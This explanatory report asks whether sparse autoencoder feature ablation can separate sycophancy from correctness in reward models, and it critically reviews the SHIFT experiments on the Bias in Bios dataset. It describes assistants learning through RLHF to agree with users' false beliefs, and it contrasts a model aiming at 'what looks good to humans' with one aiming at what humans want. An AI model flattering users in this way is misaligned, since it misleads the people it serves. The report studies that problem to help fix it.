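# Can sparse autoencoder feature ablation separate sycophancy from correctness in reward models?

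## What are reward models, sycophancy and sparse autoencoders?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Companies that build chat assistants use these scores in training, so the assistant learns to give the kinds of answer that score well. A flaw in the scores therefore becomes a flaw in the assistant. One such flaw is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. Some researchers hope to remove it by using a sparse autoencoder to find the parts of a reward model's internal activity that represent it, then switching those parts off.

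Suppose a user writes that Georgia grows more peaches than any other American state and asks for a comment. One answer agrees, and another corrects the user by saying that California grows the most. The reward model gives the agreeing answer 2.7 and the correction 1.9. These scores are invented, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, including this one, and found that it sometimes scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a correction.

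### Where the scores come from

To train a reward model, developers first collect comparisons from annotators, who may be people or other AI models. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because they are easier to give than grades. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. The developers then take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until its scores fit the annotators' choices. They usually take the score at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

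A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and the sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 50%. In the peach case the gap is 0.8, so the formula predicts that an annotator would choose the agreeing answer 69% of the time. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the annotator chose. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the agreeing answer and 1.17 if they chose the correction, in which case training narrows the gap.

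The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing, so a single score means little without another to compare it with. The formula also doesn't account for whether an answer is true. Annotators can disagree for good reasons, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Anything that regularly influenced the annotators' choices can affect the score.

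The scores then shape the assistant, most often through reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the new probability of an answer y depends on the old one like this:

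p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(β r(y))

β sets how strongly training favours responses with higher reward scores. Suppose the language model initially agrees with the user about the peaches 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. With the score gap of 0.8 and β = 1, agreement rises to 36%. With β = 3 it rises to 73%, so a modest gap in reward scores can make a minority response the usual one.

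Developers can also use the scores without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If one answer in five agrees with the user and agreeing answers always score higher, the best of eight agrees 83% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with both methods, agreement with false beliefs becomes more common when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers.

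### Sycophancy and correctness

Sycophancy means favouring what the user believes or wants to hear over what is true or well judged. Correctness is whether an answer is factually right, whatever the user believes. Some authors stretch sycophancy to cover flattery and emotional validation too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, treat praise as a behaviour of its own, and for agreement they use a grid, filled in here for the sum 18 − 12:

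| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees with the user | Genuine agreement (user: 6, answer: 6) | Sycophantic agreement (user: 5, answer: 5) |
| Answer disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement (user: 5, answer: 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user: 6, answer: 5) |

They count only questions that the model gets right when nobody suggests an answer. On other questions, a wrong answer that matches the suggestion might be an error the model would have made anyway.

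In both cells of the top row, a reader can see from the text that the answer agrees with the prompt. To tell whether the agreement is sycophantic, the reader also needs to know a fact about arithmetic, or about peaches, that the conversation may not contain.

Training data makes this worse because agreement and correctness tend to occur together. People are probably right about most of what they mention to an assistant in passing, and whenever the user is right, the correct answer also agrees with them. An annotator who picks that answer because it is correct also picks the one that agrees, and the label doesn't record the reason. Only prompts in which the user is mistaken can separate the two, and then only if the annotator notices the mistake.

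Experiments show that language models can become sycophantic when trained on such data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. As a side effect, the model learned to agree with users. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same kind of data and tests the resulting model when the user offers no answer, a right answer, or a wrong answer. The wrong-answer condition reveals the problem, because a model trained to confirm only right answers also confirms wrong ones. These models learned from example answers, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons, but the data is ambiguous in the same way.

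### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

As a reward model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The individual numbers seldom have one clear meaning, so they are poor targets for ablation (switching off). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of an SAE splitting the activation on "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" into features for a personal pronoun, an indirect object and playing sports.

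The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result (the bias) and replaces negative values with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature on that token. Each row of W_enc works as a detector for its feature. The decoder then builds the activation back up:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b_dec

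The vector vᵢ, a column of W_dec, is the direction of feature i. The rebuilt x̂ never matches x perfectly, and the remainder, ε = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs get sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the K strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on the activations of its own reward model, with K set to 64 and 16,384 features, eight times the length of the activation vector.

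In a toy example, the activation is x = (3.2, 1.1) and the SAE has three features, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder's rows are the same three vectors, every encoder bias is −0.2, and there is no decoder bias.

- Encoder: the three detectors give 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.0, then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, then −2.8 − 0.2 = −3.0. ReLU turns the last into zero, so f = (3.0, 0.9, 0).
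- Decoder: 3.0 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (3.0, 0.9).
- Error: ε = (3.2, 1.1) − (3.0, 0.9) = (0.2, 0.2), which makes the squared error 0.08. With λ = 0.01 the sparsity penalty adds 0.039.

An SAE's features don't come with labels. To label one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls the page that displays these passages a feature dashboard. Since an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, researchers now use language models for much of this work. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 500 features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety and compared its ratings with those of human annotators. More than 80% of the ratings were identical, and none differed by more than two points.

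Suppose the passages that most strongly activate feature 1 in the toy SAE all contain an answer that agrees with the user. A researcher might label the feature "agreement with the user", but that label is a guess from a sample. *A is for Absorption* documents features that seem to track a concept but fail to activate on seemingly arbitrary examples of it. Without checking the facts in each passage, the researcher also can't tell whether feature 1 responds to all agreement or only to agreement with false claims.

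### Ablation, steering and probes

Ablation means setting a feature's strength to zero, or to its average over some dataset, while the model runs. It is the operation at the centre of SHIFT, the procedure for removing unwanted cues from a classifier that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their formulation treats the reconstruction error as part of the model's computation and keeps it, so that zeroing feature i changes the activation to

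x′ = x̂ − fᵢvᵢ + ε = x − fᵢvᵢ

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the same convention. The other option is to drop the error and pass on only the edited reconstruction:

x′ = x̂ − fᵢvᵢ

This can change the result. Suppose the toy activation belongs to the agreeing answer about Georgia, and the rest of the reward model computes the score as half the first number plus the second. The original score is then 1.6 + 1.1 = 2.7, as in the opening case. Ablating feature 1 with the error kept leaves (0.2, 1.1), which scores 1.2. Feature 1 is off on the correction, so the correction still scores 1.9, which is now the higher score.

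If the error is dropped, the agreeing answer's score falls further, to 0.9. The extra drop of 0.3 is unrelated to agreement, because replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowers the score from 2.7 to 2.4 even when nothing is ablated. Every other answer's score can shift too, including those on which feature 1 was never active. In practice these shifts can be large. Marks and colleagues found that the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations they studied. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making reward models less sensitive to formatting, which drops the error. In the layers chosen for editing, reconstruction alone moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. A study that drops the error therefore needs the unablated reconstruction as its baseline. Keeping the error also has a drawback, since part of the unwanted concept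 may remain in ε, as 0.2 of the first number does in the toy case.

Steering is a broader term for changing a model's behaviour by adding, subtracting or rescaling a direction in its activations. The simplest form is x′ = x + αv, where a positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. The direction v can be an SAE feature or come from another method. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for example, take the average activation over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. Adding a fixed vector changes every token it is applied to by the same amount, whether or not the behaviour is present, while zeroing a feature removes only what that feature was contributing. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses rescaling, multiplying the strength of selected features by a factor of zero or less. A factor of zero amounts to ablation (with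 the error dropped), and a negative factor reverses the feature.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation x and estimates whether some property is present, without changing the model. A linear probe computes the probability as p = sigmoid(w·x + b). An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information but not that the model uses it, so researchers follow up with ablation or steering. What a probe learns also depends on its training examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), genuine agreements make up 29% of the examples labelled as not sycophantic, because a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify them.

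Ablation can fail in the same way. A second user might correctly write that California grows the most peaches, so the answer that agrees is also correct. If feature 1 responds to any agreement, it is active here too, and switching it off lowers the correct answer's score by the same 1.5 points as it lowered the score of the wrong answer about Georgia. If it responds only to agreement with false claims, the correct answer keeps its score. The question for the rest of this report is whether the score still tracks correctness after the sycophancy features are switched off.

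## How does feature ablation remove an unwanted cue from a classifier?

Suppose every professor in a training set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained to tell the two professions apart could rely on evidence of profession, such as the word "hospital", or on evidence of gender, such as the word "she". Both cues give the right answer on every training example, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. The cues give different answers only for a male nurse or a female professor.

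Marks and colleagues set up this situation deliberately to test SHIFT, which stands for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. The procedure starts from a classifier that someone has already trained on an ambiguous set, where the wanted and unwanted cues always point to the same label. It then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's output, and list the features with the largest effects.
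2. Have a person inspect each listed feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same ambiguous set.

Nearly all earlier methods for removing an unwanted cue need labelled examples in which that cue disagrees with the intended one, such as biographies of male nurses marked "nurse". SHIFT requires neither these examples nor advance knowledge of what the unwanted cue is.

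### The biographies and the classifier

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. A 2025 blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reprints two of them. One describes a woman who rose from nursing assistant to nurse manager at a burn treatment centre and is "the mother of two". The other describes a man with a doctorate in electrical engineering who held a series of assistant professorships. Both contain plenty of evidence for both profession and gender.

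Marks and colleagues drew two samples from this dataset. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, and they reserved it for testing.

They built their main classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each biography, they averaged the activations from the model's second-to-last layer over all the tokens. They then trained a linear probe, which served as the classifier, to predict the profession from that average, and left the language model's weights unchanged.

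On the balanced set, the classifier's predictions matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female". A perfect profession classifier would score 100% on profession and 50% on gender, because half of the professors in the balanced set are men.

Since the four groups are the same size, these two figures imply that the classifier was right about the profession of roughly 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. It had mostly learned to detect gender. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, was 24.4%.

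### Ranking features by their effect

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia's token embeddings and on three kinds of activation in each of its six layers. These 19 SAEs have 32,768 features each, or more than 600,000 in total. SHIFT first has to narrow the features down to a number that a person can read through.

The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to run the classifier twice, once normally and once with the feature set to zero. The measure m is the classifier's loss on a biography x, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of a feature with strength f is then

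IE = m(x, with f set to 0) − m(x)

A positive indirect effect (IE) means that removing the feature raises the loss, so the feature was helping the classifier get the right answer. Measuring IE exactly would take a separate run for every feature on every biography, which is far too slow.

Attribution patching is a shortcut. Backpropagation, the calculation that developers use to train neural networks, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every feature's strength in one pass. If the loss changed along a straight line as the feature's strength fell to zero, the effect would be the slope multiplied by the change in strength:

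IE ≈ (slope of m at f) × (0 − f)

Attribution patching gives an inaccurate estimate when the loss doesn't change linearly with a feature's strength. Suppose a feature for the word "she" has a strength of f = 3 in a nurse's biography that is otherwise neutral, and the classifier's probability of "nurse" is sigmoid(f). Ablating the feature lowers that probability from 95% to 50% and raises the loss by 0.64. But at f = 3 the classifier is already nearly certain, so a small change in f barely affects the loss. The slope there is only −0.047, and attribution patching multiplies it by the change in f, −3, to estimate a rise of 0.14.

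Integrated gradients is a more careful version that takes the slope at several points between zero and the feature's actual strength, then averages them:

IE ≈ (1/N) × (sum of the slopes of m at αf) × (0 − f), with α = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N − 1)/N

With N = 10, as in the paper, the estimate for the "she" feature is 0.71, much closer to the true 0.64. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features but gave estimates that were too low in the earliest parts of the network, so they used integrated gradients throughout. Integrated gradients is slower because it needs N slopes instead of one and can't process a feature in parallel with another that depends on it.

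They added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged the totals over the ambiguous set, and kept the 67 features whose average effect was above a threshold in either direction.

A high rank shows that the classifier uses a feature, but not whether it should. On the ambiguous set, features for "she" and "nurse" both rank highly because both help the classifier find the right label. The ranking method also affects which features a researcher finds. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared attribution with correlation-based methods on Gemma-2-9B, a larger Google model. Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognise demographic groups from names. For education biases, the correlation-based methods worked better.

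### Judging and removing the features

The person in the second step must therefore separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues looked up each feature on Neuronpedia, a website with feature dashboards that include the output words each feature makes more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task. One of these activated on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names. Marks and colleagues kept a feature that activated on words about nursing, including "RN" and "nurse".

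Raters found these features easier to interpret than SAE features picked at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 30 features with the largest effects on the biographies task averaged 81.5 for interpretability, against 52.8 for the random features. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have scored them differently. The paper also acknowledges that two annotators may label the same feature differently.

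In the third step, the researchers ablated the 55 features. In the fourth, they retrained the linear head on the ambiguous set, using activations from the ablated model. Retraining doesn't bring the bias back, even though gender still predicts every label in that set, because the head can only use information that remains in the activations. Once ablation has removed most of the gender signal, evidence of profession is the better predictor.

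### What the experiment found

All figures below are percentages on the balanced set and come from the paper's 2025 ICLR conference version. The 2024 preprint by Marks and colleagues gives the same results for Pythia-70M but has no random-ablation test and no results for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The preprint also leaves out the 1/N in the formula for integrated gradients.

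| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
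| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data, so it shows how well the same model can perform when its training examples separate the two cues. On Pythia, ablation alone raised profession accuracy from about 62% to 89%, and retraining brought it to 93%, equal to the oracle's. But worst-group accuracy stayed about three points below the oracle's, and gender accuracy stayed slightly above 50%.

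By the same arithmetic as before, ablation appears to have raised accuracy on the female professors and male nurses by about 60 points but lowered it on the male professors and female nurses by about 7. Some of that loss was to be expected, because the original classifier had used gender to get those two groups right.

Ablation did more harm on Gemma, where the researchers found 46 features and judged 43 irrelevant. Ablating these lowered gender accuracy almost to chance, but profession accuracy reached only 76%, and accuracy on the male professors and female nurses fell by roughly 22 points. Retraining then raised profession accuracy to 95%, so the activations still contained the information about profession, but the old head was no longer using it well.

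In the Gemma test, the researchers used the balanced set only to choose which layer to read. They picked the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They also did not ablate a group of features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text. Such features can have large effects on the output, but nobody could interpret them.

Ablating the same number of randomly chosen SAE features changed almost nothing, so SHIFT's improvement depended on which features the researchers removed. For the feature skyline, they used the balanced set to find the features most responsible for gender accuracy and ablated the same number of those. Even without the balanced set, the human choices did equally well on average on Pythia and better on the worst group. On Gemma, the skyline did somewhat better.

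They also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, the individual numbers in the model's own activations, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For example, one neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to tokens that contained capital letters or numbers, so they couldn't tell whether it carried gender or profession. For the neuron skyline, they used the balanced set to choose the neurons instead. This helped a little on Pythia and made the results worse on Gemma, because ablation can't separate two concepts carried by the same unit, and the neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for profession.

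The concept bottleneck is the strongest alternative to SHIFT in the table, and it doesn't use an SAE. The researchers listed 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "patient", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how similar each biography's averaged activation was to the model's representation of each keyword, and trained a linear classifier on those 20 numbers alone. The classifier reached 90.2% on Gemma, well above SHIFT without retraining and about five points below SHIFT with retraining. The method needs someone to list words for the wanted concept, which is easy for nursing but much harder for correctness, since true and false answers can use the same vocabulary.

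### Classifiers that behave identically

The biographies were a stand-in for a more general problem. Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set:

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in the ambiguous set

One classifier might detect nurses while the other detects women. They make the same predictions on the ambiguous set, so testing their outputs there cannot show which is which. The task is to work out which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs, and the only remaining evidence is how each one arrives at its answers.

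The problem has two forms, depending on what other data the researcher has:

- In the hard form, the researcher has no inputs from outside the ambiguous set, so no biographies of male nurses or female professors at all.
- In the relaxed form, the researcher has some of these biographies but doesn't know the right labels. They can see where the two classifiers disagree, but not which one is right.

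In both forms, the researcher may use general text unrelated to the task. Labelled examples from outside the ambiguous set would remove the problem, because the researcher could then identify the better classifier by measuring accuracy.

SHIFT is an attempt at the hard form, though the experiment examined one faulty classifier instead of comparing a good one with a bad one. The experiment may have been easier than this suggests, because the passages that the researchers read to interpret the features came from a large general corpus, which presumably includes some male nurses. Marks and colleagues acknowledge using this extra text, but point out that they used no extra labels and no extra biographies from the dataset. The extra text probably matters little here, since anyone could recognise a feature for female pronouns from the ambiguous set alone. That set couldn't rule out a feature that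 responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse, but such a feature would be very strange. With subtler concepts, the alternatives may be harder to dismiss.

The same problem arises when people train AI systems on human judgements. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes two models that behave identically in training, one with the goal "Do what the human wants" and the other with the goal "Do what looks good to humans". Both earn the same rewards as long as the humans judge every answer correctly, but they behave differently when a wrong answer looks good.

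For a reward model, the ambiguous set consists of the comparisons in which the user was right and the annotator chose the correct answer, because a model that scores correctness and one that scores agreement would fit them equally well. The claim about Georgia's peaches lies outside this set, but it is an easy case because a developer can look up the answer and label it. When nobody can check the answer, a developer may still be able to collect prompts in which users express doubtful beliefs, without knowing which answers deserve the higher score. This is the relaxed form of the problem, where a method that needs no labels would be most valuable. The second step also becomes harder, because a feature for "true" may look much like a feature for "true according to smart humans".

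Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT partly out of concern that "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" can predict the labels used to train a reward model equally well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* credits their paper with a more specific proposal to find the features that most affect a reward model's scores and ablate or scale down the irrelevant ones, to get less sycophantic models. Its authors had not seen anyone try this by 2025. They also doubted that the biographies experiment was a meaningful test of SHIFT, since deleting the gendered words from the text worked about as well.

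## Why is success on the biographies test weak evidence?

SHIFT is meant to stop the biographies classifier from using gender by removing the concept of gender from the model's activations. Another way to stop it is to remove words such as "she" and "Mrs" from the text. If both methods work equally well, the biographies experiment can't show that SHIFT removes concepts. This matters for sycophancy because a wrong answer that agrees with the user needn't contain any telltale words.

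Tim Hua and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 blog post that raised this doubt, tested it with a few simple experiments on Pythia-70M.

### Deleting words works about as well

They first split SHIFT's 55 features by where in the model they came from. Ten come from the SAE trained on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before any further processing. The embedding of "she" is the same in every biography, so these features can respond to particular words but not to their context. The other 45 come from later in the model, where it can combine information from several words.

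The next table sets their results beside those of Marks and colleagues. All figures are percentages on the balanced set.

| Change to the classifier | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Ablate only the other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| Ablate all 55 features, then retrain | 93.1 | 89.0 |
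| Delete gendered words, train on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Delete gendered words, train on layer 4 | 86.5 | – |

Ablating only the ten embedding features produces 89% of SHIFT's improvement in profession accuracy and 93% of its improvement in worst-group accuracy. Ablating only the other 45 features produces 83% and 66%. These shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because ablating either set removes much of the same information. For example, a later feature for "she" ultimately gets its input from the embedding of "she".

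Hua and colleagues then tried a method without SAEs. They deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained a new linear probe on layer 1 activations. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. The fair comparison is with SHIFT plus retraining, because both methods train the classifier after removing the gender cue. Word deletion scored a fraction of a point higher.

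The result is less clear at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used. Word deletion reached only 86.5% there, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT. It left in other evidence of gender, such as first names and the word "husband", and that evidence may have more effect at later layers. A researcher with only the ambiguous set couldn't have measured which layer was better, but anyone who suspected that a few words were causing the problem would have had good reason to try an early layer.

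In another experiment, Hua and colleagues used only the embeddings of a different language model. They deleted the gendered words from each biography, averaged the embeddings of the remaining tokens, and trained a classifier on these averages from the ambiguous set. It scored 92.7% on the balanced set. An oracle trained on balanced data with the gendered words left in scored 89%, although Hua and colleagues caution that this ranking comes from a single random seed.

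Some algebra explains why such a crude classifier works. If e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of a biography's n tokens, a linear probe on their average computes

w·(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·eₙ)/n + b

Each word therefore contributes a fixed amount, w·e, regardless of its position or context. Suppose "nurse" adds 3 points, "she" adds 2, "professor" subtracts 3, "he" subtracts 2 and all other words add nothing. The classifier predicts "nurse" if the total is positive and "professor" if it is negative. A biography with one "professor" and four uses of "she" totals −3 + 8 = 5, so the classifier labels this professor a nurse. Without the four uses of "she", the total is −3 and the classifier labels her correctly.

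The dataset makes this fix especially easy because its gender labels come from pronouns, according to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). Deleting the pronouns removes the evidence used to label each person as a man or a woman.

SHIFT may have removed the concept of gender from Pythia, or only the traces of a dozen or so common words. Either would produce the accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported. Hua and colleagues criticize the dataset rather than SHIFT itself, so they think their criticism also applies to the Gemma experiment, even though they ran their tests mainly on Pythia.

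### What the experiment did establish

A reply in the comments under the post accepted the main criticism, but said an experiment like this can test both whether the method works as intended and whether it beats simpler alternatives. SHIFT passed the first test, because retraining could have brought the bias back and didn't. It didn't pass the second, because simpler alternatives do at least as well on the biographies.

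If SHIFT succeeded here only because ablating these features amounts to deleting words, it should fail wherever word deletion fails. The commenter therefore doubted one defense of SHIFT, that there is no reason to expect it to break down on subtler concepts as word deletion would.

There is some evidence against this reading. Ablating the 45 later features helped considerably, and SHIFT also worked on Gemma without any embedding features. The commenter called this "very weak evidence" that the method would work more generally. That seems right, because a feature in a later layer can still simply detect particular words, and many of the features that Marks and colleagues removed responded to gendered pronouns or names.

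SHIFT has an advantage over word deletion because it can expose a cue nobody had suspected. Hua and colleagues knew to delete "she" because Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender. A developer who didn't know what was wrong with a classifier wouldn't know which words to delete, but could read through its most influential features and notice that many of them concern women. The developer could then fix the problem by deleting the gendered words instead of ablating the features, so the SAE's value in that case is in finding the problem.

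### Better scores on the same biographies

Other groups have improved on SHIFT's results for the biographies, but higher scores on this dataset don't answer the objection.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to give the SAEs more of the features that the task needs. They used five sample biographies to retrieve eight million tokens of similar text, then fine-tuned Pythia's SAEs on it. Ablation alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with these specialised SAEs and 76.0% with ordinary ones. After retraining, the accuracies were 89.5% and 89.0%, both close to the 89.2% that word deletion had reached.

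Part of the gain before retraining may come from how Muhamed and colleagues chose the features. They ranked the features using gender labels on the balanced set, tried ablating up to 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on held-out data. The 76.0% they compare against matches the figure Marks and colleagues obtained using human judgement, without such labels.

Unlike word deletion, SHIFT can't remove a cue if the SAE has no feature for it, so the classifier goes on using that cue. In a second experiment in the same paper, Muhamed and colleagues cut the ordinary SAEs to an eighth of their width, so that many features were missing. Ablation then brought worst-group accuracy to only 48.6%, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. When they fine-tuned the cut-down SAEs on the retrieved text, the two figures rose to 78.8% and 88.5%.

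Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, were mainly after speed. They replaced SHIFT's search for influential features with a sparse linear regression, which predicts the profession from the SAE features while pushing most of the weights to zero. A person still picked out the features related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, finding and ablating the features took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the manual inspection. These are the results after retraining, next to two simpler methods:

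| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression, with retraining | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Sparse probing | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7 | 91.5 |

Sparse probing trains a classifier on a small number of SAE features. The concept bottleneck, which is the keyword method from the original experiment and uses no SAE, ties for the best worst-group accuracy. Yin and colleagues didn't include word deletion in this comparison, but it would probably have done well, since the biographies and gender labels are the same as before.

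### Product reviews

A harder test needs two concepts that can't be identified from a handful of words. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) keeps the biographies but adds Amazon reviews, where the two concepts are the product category and whether the review is positive or negative. An ambiguous set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs.

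They wanted a way to compare SAEs with one another, so they automated SHIFT and turned its outcome into a score:

S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

On the balanced set, A_biased is the accuracy of the original classifier, A_ablated is the accuracy of the same classifier after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. A score of 1 means ablation closed the whole gap between A_biased and A_oracle, and 0 means it closed none of it. The original Pythia experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

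Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, took over judging the features. For each feature, it read the five passages that activated the feature most strongly and the five output words that the feature promoted most, then rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues refined the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples. The resulting agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The judge's usual mistake was to give a rating of 0 to features that were related to the concept. Agreement was middling even on a concept as plain as gender, which is discouraging for automating judgements about sycophancy.

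They also tried replacing the judge with a second probe, trained on labels for the unwanted concept, to pick the features. This was much faster and usually led to similar conclusions about which SAEs were better.

On Pythia, with biographies of professors and nurses, the best SAE raised profession accuracy from 72% to 91% and lowered gender accuracy from 77% to 52%. On Gemma-2-2B, the classifier had mostly learned to detect profession, so the researchers reversed the task and tried to remove the profession cue instead. Gender accuracy then rose from 64% to 83%, while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. The cue a classifier relied on depended on the language model and on training details such as batch size. The reversed task also has a trivial solution, because the gender labels come from pronouns and a program that counted "he" and "she" would do very well.

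Karvonen and colleagues also ran the embedding-only ablation that Hua and colleagues later replicated, and got nearly the same result (86%). They found that a single SAE of a newer type, trained on layer 4, reached 90%, compared with 88% for the original set of SAEs spread across the model. So SHIFT doesn't need embedding features to succeed. But the classifier reads its activations from layer 4 too, and a feature there can still amount to a detector for "she".

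The reviews look more promising as a test of whether SHIFT can do more than word deletion. A list that included "terrible" and "refund" would catch many negative reviews, but it would miss "I wanted to love this", and deleting "love" would not make that review easier to interpret. The commenter who replied to Hua and colleagues suggested comparing SHIFT with word deletion on the reviews. Karvonen and colleagues used the reviews only with Gemma, because classifiers built on Pythia recognised product categories poorly, and reported that their findings about SAEs carried over. But they were comparing SAEs with each other, so their results don't show whether a word list would have worked.

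### A benchmark built on SHIFT

The score became part of a standard benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which ran eight evaluations on more than 200 SAEs. One of these evaluations, spurious correlation removal, adapts SHIFT and uses the same two datasets, the biographies and the reviews.

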